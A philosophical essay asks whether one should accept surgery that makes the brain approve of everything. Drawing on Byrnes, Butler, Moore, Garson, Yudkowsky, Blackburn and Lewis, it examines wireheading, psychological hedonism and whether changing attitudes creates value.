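# Rewiring one's own brain for maximum pleasure: whether one would endorse it, and whether a feeling of reward settles what one values

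## The argument for making the brain say "yay" as often as possible

Moral philosophers disagree about whether things are good because they please someone or whether pleasure is only one good thing among many. To examine the question, suppose a surgeon offers to make a safe, painless and permanent change to your brain. Afterwards, your brain will always react to everything it considers, whether a sunrise or a parking fine, with the strongest positive response it can produce. Should you accept?

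The Dalai Lama was willing to accept a milder version of the surgeon's offer. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, quotes him at a 2005 neuroscience congress, where he volunteered to be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions, provided it left his intelligence and critical mind intact. The surgeon's offer has no such condition, and a brain that approves of everything may have little critical capacity left.

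The case for accepting is short. Call the brain's positive response to whatever it is considering a "yay". Then:

1. What you value is whatever your brain responds to with "yay".
2. So things go better, by your lights, the more "yay" there is.
3. The change produces the most "yay".
4. So you should endorse the change.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, and its parts have separate defenders. Steven Byrnes (2023) comes closest to premise 1 in *Valence & Normativity*. In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain produces a thought and another gives it a positive or negative valence. Ice cream gets a "yay" from Byrnes's own brain, and poverty gets a "boo". If the plan "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed. Byrnes argues that everything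 normative in human life, from wanting a sandwich to wanting justice for the oppressed, is ultimately built from valence.

Other writers hold views close to premise 1. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* proposes that the "yumminess" a person feels when imagining something measures their values, which is a weaker claim because a measurement can be wrong. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Joe Carlsmith notes that anti-realists, who deny that there is an objective moral truth, treat something like brute desire or preference as what drives normative life. Byrnes does not quite accept the premise. He thinks the question of what "values" are is mostly about definitions, and he prefers to define them as what people tell you when you ask them. He expects their answers to differ, often badly, from what moves them to act.

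Premise 2 is the contentious part of the argument. Its most candid defender is probably the pseudonymous writer muflax (2011), who in *Why No Wireheading?* collected every objection to a life of artificial bliss that a search could turn up and found none of them remotely plausible. Muflax argues that people mistake their feelings about states of the world for caring about the world directly. On this view, people predict which actions will bring a rewarding feeling, act, and drop the activity if the feeling doesn't come. If you got something you wanted and felt nothing, the natural conclusion would be that you predicted badly or that someone cheated you, not that you valued the thing for its own sake.

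A philosophical theory of pleasant feeling gives premise 2 some support. *Valence* (Barlassina, 2021) summarises a view Barlassina developed with Max Khan Hayward, on which a mental state feels good because its content is a command about itself: "More of me!" A bad feeling carries the opposite command. If that is right, the pleasure of eating ice cream is already partly about pleasure, and every "yay" includes a drive towards more "yay". The theory explains why pleasant states motivate us to prolong them, but it does not establish premise 2, because it leaves open how much weight a person should give that motivation. An itch, for example, comes with a strong urge to scratch, but people with eczema have good reason to resist it.

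The usual reply to the argument is that the brain responds with "yay" to friends, discoveries and justice, so those are the things the person values. On this view, the brain need not respond with "yay" to its own "yays", so a world with more of them need not be any better by that person's standards. Someone who replies this way can accept premise 1 in full but rejects the step from 1 to 2.

Muflax responds by asking what "valuing" is supposed to be, beyond a feeling of reward, and how anyone knows they are doing it. Perhaps people notice an odd sensation and build a large theory on it, as when someone mistakes indigestion for the Holy Ghost. The question is fair, and a reply has to explain what caring about a friend involves beyond the warm feeling the friend produces.

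### Wireheading

The offer is a form of wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without the events that normally trigger it. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* describes an imaginary counter in someone's head that determines how satisfied they are. The counter ordinarily goes up when they achieve something, and wireheading is turning it up by hand.

Some definitions of wireheading settle the argument in advance. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate has taken place, gives a narrow definition (artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, usually by electric current) and a broad one, which covers any method of maximising a good feeling that "fails to realize what we value". Under the broad definition, nobody could coherently value being a wirehead, but whether anyone could is the question in dispute. Qualia Computing's *Wireheading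 Done Right* (2016) defines a wirehead more favourably, as anyone who has rebuilt their own reward system to be permanently happy. This definition is the closest to the surgeon's offer. It requires no wire and leaves open whether the change is a mistake.

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction, most likely from Larry Niven's Known Space stories, in which addicts run current into the pleasure centres of their brains and usually die of neglecting everything else. Reference works often date it to Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". A contributor to the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found only "current addiction" in that story, but found "wirehead" in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but did not cite a page. AISafety.info instead traces the term to laboratory experiments in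 which rats pressed levers to receive current through electrodes in their brains. The two accounts are compatible if novelists coined the word for an idea that came from the rat experiments.

### Four things "yay" can mean

So far "yay" has covered at least four different things, and much of the argument's appeal depends on leaving them mixed.

Liking is the pleasure a person takes in something while having it, and wanting is the motivational pull towards it. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, describes trying to write a novel. He loved it, and thought so every second he was writing. But he had plenty of liking and very little wanting, so he could not make himself sit down and start, and he never got past the second chapter.

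Alexander illustrates wanting with a can of Pringles. For most of his life he has had no desire for Pringles, and he likes dozens of other foods more. After he eats one crisp, his motivation to eat a second rises sharply, but his opinion of how they taste doesn't change.

Reward here means a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought came just before it. In Byrnes's example, opening Twitter has often led straight to seeing a "like" notification, so the brain gradually transfers the notification's appeal to opening the site. A person can pick up the habit this way without ever deciding that Twitter is worth the time.

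Endorsement is approval that a person stands by on reflection, and it can conflict with the other three. Byrnes describes a smoker who is trying to quit. The idea of a cigarette has a strong positive charge, so the smoker smokes. But the smoker also comes to dislike having the urge, because it gets in the way of quitting.

The result of the surgery depends on which of these it increases. Maximal liking would make every moment delightful. Maximal wanting sounds much worse. Alexander points out that someone who paid a black-market surgeon to stimulate the wrong circuit could end up with no happiness, only a desperate need to keep the current running. Maximal reward would strengthen whatever the patient happened to be doing at the time, including staring at the wall. Maximal endorsement would make the patient endorse cruelty as firmly as kindness.

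In Byrnes's model, the "yay" signal sorts thoughts, so that some stay and lead to action while others give way. If turning up wanting gave every thought the same top score, the signal would no longer favour getting up over staying in bed, or either over walking into traffic. The patient would then seem to have lost the means of preferring anything, including the new condition.

The premises use "yay" in different senses. Premise 1 is most believable if "yay" means endorsement, since people do tend to count what they stand by as their values and to disown the cigarette. Premise 3 is most believable if "yay" means reward or pleasure, which an electrode might plausibly deliver. Byrnes, whose model gives premise 1 much of its support, says in the introduction to his series that his "valence" is closer to motivation than to pleasure, while Muflax uses "reward" as shorthand for any enjoyable feeling.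 A reader who takes premise 1 from Byrnes and premise 3 from Muflax has therefore changed the meaning of "yay" partway through the argument. Giovanna Colombetti's *Appraising Valence* finds that emotion researchers also use "valence" in many ways, and traces some of their conceptual problems to confusing the valence of an emotion with the valence of its parts.

None of this refutes the argument, because a defender can choose one meaning, most obviously liking. LessWrong's summary says that most forms of wireheading now imagined might only make people want more of it, but that there seems to be no reason why a form that produces real pleasure could not be found. We can stipulate that the surgeon is offering that form. This protects premise 3, but it turns premise 1 into the much stronger claim that people value only what gives them pleasure.

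### "Boo" and "hurrah" in moral philosophy

The words "yay" and "boo" also recall emotivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. A. J. Ayer gave a famous early statement of it in 1936. On this view, calling stealing wrong is roughly like booing it.

Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends objective moral truth, raises a linguistic objection in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He points out that "I believe hurray for the Dodgers" is odd English because belief is an attitude towards a proposition, and a cheer is not a proposition. "I believe stealing is wrong", by contrast, sounds normal. Caplan finds this sort of evidence less telling because people often phrase cheers as assertions. For example, "Dodgers rule!" means almost the same as "Yay for the Dodgers!"

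Whoever is right, emotivism is a theory about what moral sentences do, and premise 1 is a theory about what a person's values consist of, so you can hold either without the other. Emotivism doesn't imply premise 2 either. Someone who cheers for the Dodgers wants them to win, and would not be satisfied to learn that they had lost while the cheering grew louder.

### Would people accept, should they, and would it be good for them?

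Disputes about the offer to wirehead often confuse predicting whether people would accept it with other questions. Byrnes (2026) observes that plenty of humans would choose not to wirehead, and the replies to muflax show that individuals differ widely. One respondent knew people who would accept permanent bliss immediately. The same person expected to be content with it for life once it began, but still preferred, beforehand, to refuse it and make art. Another called it death, because someone walks into a room and never again affects anything outside it.

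The undated blog post *You misunderstand wireheading* offers a causal explanation for the reluctance. A brain that learns from reward repeats what brought reward in the past rather than seeking whatever would bring the most reward in the future, so people who have never had an electrode feel no pull towards one. The post grants that anyone who tried the electrode would then want to spend their life attached to it. The causal explanation doesn't justify the refusal, since people also feel no pull towards good things they have never tried.

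The numbered argument addresses a separate question, whether people would be right to accept by their own values. Brian Tomasik, in *How Likely Is Wireheading?*, answers with a formula that weights different people's happiness. Suppose a person gives their own happiness a weight of 1, that of each of their two children and their brother 0.5, their spouse's 0.3 and their best friend's 0.1. Tomasik then considers a variant of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would convince its user that they, their family and the world were all perfectly happy. The machine would do very well on the user's own happiness but leave the other terms unsatisfied, because the user would no longer be around to look after anyone.

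In this illustrative weighting, the five other people have a combined weight of 1.9. If the machine added 10 units to the user's happiness and reduced each of the others' happiness by 6, the weighted total would fall by 1.4, and the user should decline. If it reduced theirs by 5 each, the total would rise by 0.5, and the user should plug in. So if only happiness counts, caring about others gives a reason to refuse that enough bliss can outweigh. Tomasik's fuller picture also includes values such as justice, knowledge and "real" art, which a person may refuse to trade for any amount of happiness.

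Suppose a mother turns the surgeon down for her children's sake. By her own values, she was right to refuse. The change might still have been good for her, just as a job abroad might have been. Hedonists about value, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself, will say that she gave up an enormous benefit, whatever she thinks about it.

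## The difference between what the brain approves of and the approval itself

The mother who turns the surgeon down for her children's sake approves of her children doing well. It doesn't follow that she also approves of that approval, and she may never have thought about whether she does.

In this section a "yay" is an act of approval strong enough to make the person pursue what they approve of. An act of approval has an object. If you approve of a friend's recovery, the object is the recovery, which takes place in the friend's body. The approving takes place in your head. The argument for the surgery slides from one to the other:

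- I pursue only things that get a "yay".
- Therefore, what I pursue is "yays".

The fact that people choose what their brains approve of doesn't show that they value the approval itself. If an editor prints only the stories she likes, that doesn't make them stories about her likes. She also wouldn't want a drug that made her like every submission, because she would then fill the magazine with stories she now thinks are bad.

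The brain can evaluate an increase in "yays", just as it can evaluate a friend's recovery or a parking fine. Suppose you picture yourself after the operation, pleased by the fine, and your brain responds with "boo". Then someone who fully believes that you pursue only what gets a "yay" should expect you to refuse the operation. If your brain responds with "yay", they should expect you to accept. The prediction depends on how your brain responds to the offer now, and the number of "yays" the surgery would produce doesn't settle that.

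G. E. Moore, in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), traced the mistake to an ambiguity in "because". Someone may want a glass of port "because of pleasure" in two senses. On Moore's account, the idea of drinking the port is pleasant now, and that pleasure helps to cause the desire. On the hedonist's account, the drinker thinks of a future pleasure and wants that. Moore borrowed F. H. Bradley's contrast between "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure". If the thought is merely pleasant, pleasure is a cause of the desire and the port is its object. Moore was willing to grant, though he did not assert, that pleasure helps to cause every desire. He thought this did not support hedonism, because the drinker can hardly be seeking a pleasure they already have.

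Moore also argued that a desire for pleasure alone could not lead anyone to choose port over wormwood. This argument is less convincing, since a hedonist can answer that the drinker wants pleasure and chooses port because they believe port will provide it.

In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) bases two theories on a similar distinction. Inferential hedonism holds that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure, and want other things because they believe those things will bring it. Reinforcement hedonism holds that people can ultimately desire anything, but that such a desire lasts only if getting the thing, or imagining getting it, is pleasant. Under this theory, someone who never sees world peace can still want it all their life, because imagining it is pleasant enough to sustain the desire.

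Garson's main evidence comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water, and the experimenter made it nauseous hours later. The rat went on seeking sugar water until it tasted some again, felt sick at once, and quickly lost interest. The rat's goal had been sugar water all along, and the nausea changed that goal. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could explain this result too. He also says reinforcement hedonism would be undermined if a single cause turned out to produce pleasure and strengthen desires, with the pleasure itself having no effect on the desires. Experiments that separate liking from wanting are therefore relevant to the theory.

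Reinforcement hedonism, even if true, does not support the surgeon, because it could hold for every desire a person has without any of those desires being for pleasure. Inferential hedonism, which is what philosophers usually mean by psychological hedonism, would support the surgeon. If people ultimately want only their own pleasure, and "yays" are pleasures, then people ultimately want "yays". Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, took the real question to be whether people desire any results other than their own feelings, and set aside whether pleasure normally comes with an impulse to prolong it.

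### A parent's four outcomes

Suppose a dying parent has a daughter who is sailing home through a storm. The parent cannot help her and will not live to learn how the voyage ended. The daughter may be safely ashore or still in danger. A message from the harbour, which could be mistaken, may reassure the parent, or the parent may lie awake worrying because no message comes.

| Outcome | Score if only the parent's calm counts | Score if only the daughter's safety counts | Score if safety counts 10 and calm counts 1 |
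|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter safe, parent reassured | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Daughter safe, parent worried | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Daughter in danger, parent reassured | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Daughter in danger, parent worried | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are only illustrative. If asked before the storm to rank the outcomes, most parents would presumably rather worry about a safe daughter than feel calm about one in danger. A parent who ranks them that way cares more about the daughter's safety than about their own peace of mind. The usual hedonist explanations don't apply here, because the parent has no later grief to avoid and no rescue to organise.

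The parent feels exactly the same whether the reassuring message is true or mistaken. So anyone who would prefer it to be true, even slightly, cares about something besides the feeling.

If the daughter is safe, though, nearly every parent would rather be calm than worried, so reassurance also has some value. Parents may disagree if she is in danger. Some would want the comfort of a mistaken message, while others would hate to be wrong about their child, and the last column is inaccurate for them.

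Suppose the surgeon offers permanent reassurance to an ordinary parent, whose worry can lead to useful action. If safety is worth 10 points and calm is worth 1, a parent who would otherwise worry gains one point of calm from the operation. The operation is worth having only if the lost vigilance raises the probability of danger by less than ten percentage points. If safety is worth 1,000 points, the limit is a tenth of a percentage point. A parent can therefore value reassurance and still have good reason to refuse the operation.

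A hedonist may reply that the dying parent finds it painful now to think of the daughter in danger, and picks whichever outcome is least painful to think about. That may be what causes the choice. But if the parent's aim were relief from the thought, a drug that let the parent cheerfully choose the dangerous outcome and then forget having chosen it would work just as well. The hedonist can add that the thought of taking the drug is painful too, but it is painful because the daughter would still be in danger.

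### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler made the most famous argument against psychological hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections such as revenge, ambition and love of one's neighbour. Self-love aims at something internal, while the particular affections aim at external things, as hunger aims at food. Butler argued that eating food would give no more delight than swallowing a stone if people did not already have an appetite for food and not for stones. Since the pleasure presupposes a desire for the food, he concluded that people desire the food itself, as distinct from the pleasure.

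Butler also concluded that a person with only self-love could not be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying desires other than self-love. In the 1729 preface, he added that such a person's self-love would have nothing left to pursue except the avoidance of pain.

The premise that pleasure depends on a prior desire is too strong if it covers every pleasure. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, points out that a cool breeze can please someone who had no prior desire for it. But many pleasures seem to depend on a desire, and Butler's argument requires only that some do.

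Sober (1992) raises a more serious objection, arguing that Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. Suppose a traveller hears that durian is delicious, expects to enjoy it, and so comes to want some. The pleasure of eating it may well depend on wanting it, but the expectation of pleasure produced that want, as a hedonist would predict.

Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, tried to close this gap by arguing that nobody can expect gratification from a kind deed unless they already want to do it. Tilley rejects this argument too, because people can expect pleasure from something they don't yet want, for instance when someone they trust recommends it.

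A bolder hedonist might claim that wanting a watch is the same as wanting the pleasure of having one. Nilsson (2013) thinks Butler refuted this claim. Tilley disagrees, because such a hedonist would read "appetite for food" as "appetite for the pleasure of food", and on that reading Butler's conclusion does not follow.

Tilley does find a use for the argument. People notice that getting what they want usually feels good, and infer that the good feeling was what they wanted. If Butler's premise is true, a better explanation in many of these cases is that getting the thing felt good because they wanted it. This weakens muflax's case for premise 2, which relied on how people react when success brings no feeling. Feeling nothing may only mean that they had stopped wanting the thing, or had wanted something slightly different.

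The surgeon promises that swallowing the stone will be as pleasant as eating the food. Butler was describing unaltered brains, so his argument can't show that the promise is false. But it does show how much the operation would change. People ordinarily feel many of their pleasures when they get something they wanted, while the patient would feel them whatever happened.

### The discovery pill

The futurist Greg Stock once argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes telling Stock that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that actual scientific work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

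Stock and Yudkowsky surprised each other. Stock counted it in the pill's favor that it would be more fun than science, but Yudkowsky saw this as a danger because the pill might end his interest in doing science.

Yudkowsky grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he values the pain relief for its own sake, but it need not be his most important reason for taking the tablet. He argues that reducing all value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only consideration in every decision, not just that it is involved in most decisions or is the most important consideration in all of them. He credits this test to a paper by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

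The test sets the right standard for a claim about everything people value, because a single exception would refute such a claim. But the test doesn't make exceptions easy to confirm. Yudkowsky's evidence is his own report of what he cares about, and a hedonist will say he has misread himself.

He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it, whereas the pill supplies the joy without the discovery. He does not think discoveries have value with nobody around to enjoy them, and he would not value a screensaver making beautiful pictures that no one ever saw. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences in some way.

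This goes further than the scoring in the parent's case, where calm added a point whether or not the daughter was safe. If the worth of joy depends on what it is about, even intense delight at a parking fine may add very little. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how much value remains when one part is missing, and the amount probably varies. A daughter's safety seems to keep most of its value for a parent who never hears of it, perhaps because the daughter can enjoy being safe herself.

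One reader of the essay doubted that the pill could work, because the user would look for an accomplishment and find none. A manufacturer might solve this by adding a false memory of a discovery, or by making the user stop looking. With the false memory, the user would be in much the same position as the parent with the mistaken message.

### "It must make him happy to value that"

Another reader accused Yudkowsky of stopping the inquiry too soon. Not everyone values discovery, so the reader thought it natural to ask why Yudkowsky does, and answered that "it must make him happy to value that". The reader added that if someone seems to act against their own happiness, this only means that happiness comes in different kinds or levels.

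It is hard to see what behaviour could count against this claim if every apparent exception is treated as another kind of happiness. The reader partly concedes this, describing happiness as a terminal value "by definition, not by evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry considers a similar move, in which hedonists make favouring pleasure part of the definition of a motive. This makes their claim true but trivial, and critics can restate the disagreement in other words.

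The trivial version, which defines "happiness" as whatever ultimately moves a person, wouldn't help the surgeon either. Yudkowsky's happiness would then include making actual discoveries, which an operation on his brain can't provide.

A hedonist making a substantive claim must say what would refute it. One candidate is a person who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure or relief at all. Garson mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively want more of their medication although they don't greatly enjoy it, and who may know this. He considers such cases awkward for inferential hedonism but not decisive. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told him of no well-documented human case of someone strongly desiring something while expecting no pleasure from it.

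The reader may still be right about what caused the desire. Perhaps Yudkowsky would have lost interest in discovery long ago if caring about it had never felt good. That would explain why his desire lasted, but it wouldn't make it a desire for the feeling. The same reader would normally refuse the pill too, saying that they enjoy feeling that their state of mind comes from their own thoughts. But Stock's pill offers more enjoyment than it takes away, so someone who refuses it anyway seems to want their thoughts to be their own for reasons beyond enjoyment.

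### Ends that might be means in disguise

A hedonist can also accept that people sincerely believe they value friends and discoveries for their own sake, but argue that they have overlooked that these are means to pleasure. A soldier with no belief in an afterlife might choose a painful death to save his comrades. The hedonist can suggest that deep down he did expect a joyful afterlife, or that he wanted half a second's pleasure at his own heroism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that hedonists can generally produce a story like this, but that doesn't make it the more plausible explanation. A man who wanted only to maximise his pleasure and minimise his pain would also have little reason to accept a painful death for half a second of pleasure.

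Someone who wants a thing only as a means loses interest in it once they get the end another way. A person who wants money only to buy a house, for example, stops wanting the money once a relative gives them the house. If the dying parent wanted the daughter's safety only as a means to reassurance, a convincing false message that she was safe should satisfy them just as well. A parent who would still choose her safety over the message doesn't seem to want her safety only as a means.

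This test is good but not conclusive evidence. Garson discusses a reply by the philosopher Stephen Stich, who suggests that the belief linking a child's welfare to the parent's pleasure might be so deeply held that no contrary evidence could change it. A hedonist parent with such a belief would go on protecting the child just as a loving parent would, so we could not easily tell the two apart with thought experiments.

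Sober and Wilson give an evolutionary argument that the loving parent is more likely. Natural selection could have made parents care for children by giving them an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, or by giving them an ultimate desire for pleasure, pleasure in childcare, and a belief connecting the two. Both designs need the same basic machinery of beliefs and desires, and neither obviously uses more energy. But the hedonist design has more parts that can fail, such as the connecting belief, so it should be less reliable. Garson thinks that even with Stich's deeply buried belief, it would be slightly less reliable, which could matter over evolutionary time. This gives some support to the simpler design, though natural selection has produced plenty of clumsy arrangements, and Garson himself calls the evidence defeasible.

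Garson allows that an instrumental desire, which is for something as a means to something else, can become an ultimate one. For example, a child who starts playing the piano for praise may later care about playing well even when nobody is listening.

Psychological hedonism therefore remains possible, but the surgeon's argument needs it to be true, and the fact that people pursue what gets a "yay" does not establish it. The distinction between act and object does not rule out valuing pleasure, because pleasure may be one of the things a person approves of. Butler thought that everyone has a general desire for their own happiness alongside their other desires, and the dying parent would rather be calm than worried if the daughter is safe. A brain can respond to its own responses with "boo", as Byrnes's smoker does to the urge for a cigarette, or with "yay". If Barlassina and Hayward are right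 that pleasure carries the command "More of me!", some pull towards more pleasure may even be built in. Someone who really does value bliss above friends, discoveries and justice can accept the surgeon's offer without confusing approval with what is approved of.

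## Whether changing attitudes creates value if value depends on attitudes

The surgeon has another argument that doesn't depend on psychological hedonism. Many philosophers think nothing would be good or bad if nobody had any attitudes. If they are right, a surgeon who makes a brain approve of everything would seem to make everything good, and a patient who refuses would seem to be turning down a great deal of value. In this section, a "yay" is whatever kind of approving attitude makes things good according to a given theory.

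The argument needs a further premise about which attitudes count. Suppose the patient deplores a famine on Monday, and the surgeon operates on Tuesday. On Wednesday the patient approves of the famine as warmly as of everything else, although the same people are still starving. The famine has become good only if the patient's attitudes on Wednesday determine its value then. If Monday's attitudes still determine it, the surgeon has only produced someone who approves of something bad.

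### Simple subjectivism

Simple subjectivists hold that people who call a thing good are reporting their own approval of it. "Good" might then mean "what the speaker approves of when speaking" or "what the speaker approves of at the time under discussion". The difference rarely matters, because people's attitudes usually change slowly, but it matters a lot for the surgeon's patient.

| What the patient says | If attitudes at the moment of speaking count | If attitudes at the time under discussion count |
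|---|---|---|
| On Monday: "The famine is bad" | True | True |
| On Monday: "The famine will be good on Wednesday" | False | True |
| On Wednesday: "The famine is good" | True | True |
| On Wednesday: "The famine was bad on Monday" | False | True |

If the truth of a value claim depends on the speaker's attitudes at the time, the patient can truthfully say on Monday that the famine will still be bad on Wednesday, and on Wednesday can truthfully call it good. The two statements don't conflict, just as "I'm hungry" before lunch doesn't conflict with "I'm not hungry" after it. The operation changes what the patient can truthfully say, but it improves nothing by the standard the patient used in deciding whether to have it.

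The surgeon would prefer that what is good at a given time depend on the patient's attitudes at that time. The patient can then truthfully say on Monday that everything will be good on Wednesday. But this means only that the patient will approve of everything on Wednesday, which the surgeon had already promised. Whether having the operation is good, as of Monday, depends on whether the patient approves of it on Monday. If the surgeon replies that more good is always better, that assumes the patient approves of approving of more things. The patient may not, like the mother who turned the surgeon down.

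Letting attitudes at the time under discussion count also has troubling results. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) considers a version of this view in which an action is wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it at the time. If a change in the atmosphere made people approve of torture for fun, it would become permissible. Vallentyne finds this crazy as an account of what is wrong, but more plausible as a way of judging people from their own perspective. Doing nothing about the famine makes perfect sense from the patient's perspective on Wednesday, but that is hardly a reason to acquire that perspective.

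### Blackburn's reply

Expressivists, whose views descend from emotivism, deny that moral statements describe the speaker. Someone who says "the famine is bad" expresses disapproval, but the sentence is about the famine. Critics often suspect that expressivists must still accept something like "if we approved of cruelty, it would be good".

Simon Blackburn (2006), in *Must we Weep for Sentimentalism?*, answers that a claim of this kind is itself a moral claim. To assess it, we imagine people who approve of cruelty and use our own attitudes to judge what they do. A society whose members neglect their children and admire neglectful parents seems to him at least as bad as one whose members only neglect their children. He would explain why the neglect is wrong mainly by pointing to the children's unmet needs, not his own disapproval, and the parents' approval of themselves does nothing to meet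 those needs.

Blackburn thinks his critics confuse a harmless claim with a "deadly" one. The harmless claim is that parents who don't feel their obligations are likely to neglect their children. The deadly claim is that such parents have no obligations. He compares obligations to debts, which don't shrink when the debtor stops caring about them. Likewise, the patient can correctly predict, "After the operation I won't condemn the famine." But anyone who cares about the starving will reject the claim "After the operation there will be nothing to condemn."

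He allows that attitudes do make the difference in some cases. In an imaginary community where people are offended by getting a present in return for one they gave, giving a return present really is wrong, and it would stop being wrong if they stopped minding. The same may be true of minor dislikes. If you hate the colour of your kitchen and nobody else cares, learning to like it solves the problem as well as repainting would. So a surgeon could improve some things by changing attitudes, but you would have to use the attitudes you already have to decide, case by case, which things those are.

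Christopher Peacocke tried to show that expressivism still makes value depend on attitudes. He proposed evaluating moral claims relative to both the attitudes we judge from and the situation we judge. If we hold the situation fixed and vary the attitudes, he argued, the expressivist must admit that the correct verdict varies too. Blackburn replies that varying the attitudes only shows what different people would think. It may be true that the Iraq war was justified from George Bush's point of view, but it doesn't follow that the war was justified. Similarly, the patient's approval on Wednesday doesn't imply that the famine is good.

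In *Quasi-Dependence* (2020), Selim Berker raises a different objection to Blackburn, who treats "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Berker argues that an "if" claim can be true when the corresponding "because" claim is false. Suppose an act is required exactly when it maximises happiness. Then if a particular act weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness, but being required isn't what makes it maximise happiness. If Berker is right, Blackburn hasn't explained what it would mean for value to depend on attitudes. But the surgeon's argument relies on the "if" claim, since the offer creates value only if the famine would become good once the patient approved of it. Blackburn can reject that claim whatever "because" means.

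### Lewis's theory and the word "actually"

Dispositional theories look more promising for the surgeon, because they define value by how people would respond to things. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) explains these terms. To value something is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person is fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. "We" may cover everyone who shares the relevant dispositions or, in the narrowest case, only the speaker.

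This leaves room for mistakes. Someone may want fame, and be glad to want it, only because they have never properly imagined living with it. The theory also makes the surgeon's job harder, because a patient who craved seasickness but wished the craving would stop would not value seasickness in Lewis's sense. The operation would have to change the patient's second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, as well as ordinary ones.

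Suppose value depends on attitudes in such a way that changing attitudes creates value. Lewis worried about a similar possibility, that people might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above everything else (quoted in Koons 2003, *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*). It seems wrong to say that these would then have been values. One remedy, called rigidifying, is to fix the standard to the dispositions we actually have.

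"Actually" takes us back from an imagined situation to the real one. In "If the train had been late, we would have arrived later than we actually did", the last few words refer to the real arrival. Now suppose that nobody has had the operation, and consider the sentence "If everyone had had the operation, seasickness would have been a value." We can spell it out in two ways:

- If everyone had had the operation, seasickness would have been something people were then disposed to value.
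- If everyone had had the operation, seasickness would have been something we are actually disposed to value.

The version without "actually" is true, because people would value seasickness after the operation. Adding "actually" makes it false, because our real dispositions are against seasickness and imagining an operation doesn't change them.

Adding "actually" to the standard isn't enough if the patient has the operation, because the patient's dispositions on Wednesday will then be as actual as those on Monday. The standard must also specify a time, so that it refers to what we are actually disposed to value now, on Monday. The fixed theories that Vallentyne discusses specify both a situation and a time.

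The surgeon's offer may fail even on a theory without a fixed standard. Vallentyne notes that disapproval can plausibly make an action wrong only if people are responding to something about the action, such as the pain it causes. The patient's brain responds in the same way to a sunrise and a famine, so its approval isn't a response to anything in particular about either. An operation could avoid this problem if it reversed the patient's preferences but left the patient able to tell things apart. A dispositional theorist would need a fixed standard or a stricter account of ideal conditions to rule out that operation.

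Vallentyne concludes that theories with a fixed standard are really forms of objectivism. He compares "wrong" to "water", which people might explain as the clear stuff in rivers, but which names a substance with a particular chemical structure. If something else flowed in the rivers, it wouldn't be water. Similarly, our disapproval may pick out some feature of actions, such as causing needless pain, and "wrong" then names that feature. Attitudes help to explain what the word means, but an action can keep the feature whatever anyone later feels about it.

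### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky, who refused Stock's discovery pills, holds a related view. He thinks "right" names a fixed standard, not whatever a brain outputs. As a rough comparison, if someone rewires a pocket calculator to display 6 when you enter 2 + 3, the sum is still 5 and the calculator no longer adds correctly. On this view, the patient's approval of the famine on Wednesday doesn't make it right, and the patient's brain no longer tracks what the patient meant by "right" on Monday.

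Luke Muehlhauser, in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, describes the standard as a massive logical function, far too complicated to sum up in a phrase such as "maximise pleasure". People can't inspect its structure, which is supposed to explain Moore's observation that whatever simple definition of "good" someone offers, it still seems sensible to ask whether the thing defined is good. If the function is this complicated, a surgeon who maximised one simple signal would be unlikely to satisfy it.

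Unlike Lewis's remedy, Yudkowsky's view doesn't rely on the word "actually". On his view, the standard's answer about a famine is the same in every imaginable situation, just as the answer to a sum is. Facts about the human brain explain only why people use this standard rather than another.

### Is a fixed standard unfair to the later self?

On Wednesday, the patient can likewise fix the standard to Wednesday's attitudes and conclude that on Monday they failed to see the merits of famine. Fixing the standard to Monday's attitudes then seems to favour those attitudes only because they came first.

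Lewis said that his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that "it comes too close for comfort". According to Koons, Lewis also suspected that rigidifying made this worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

A fixed standard may also stop motivating people. López de Sa (2006) argues that realism about values, including the dispositional kind, can't explain the connection between value and motivation. In an extreme case, the patient could admit on Wednesday that the famine is bad by Monday's standard and yet feel no inclination to send food.

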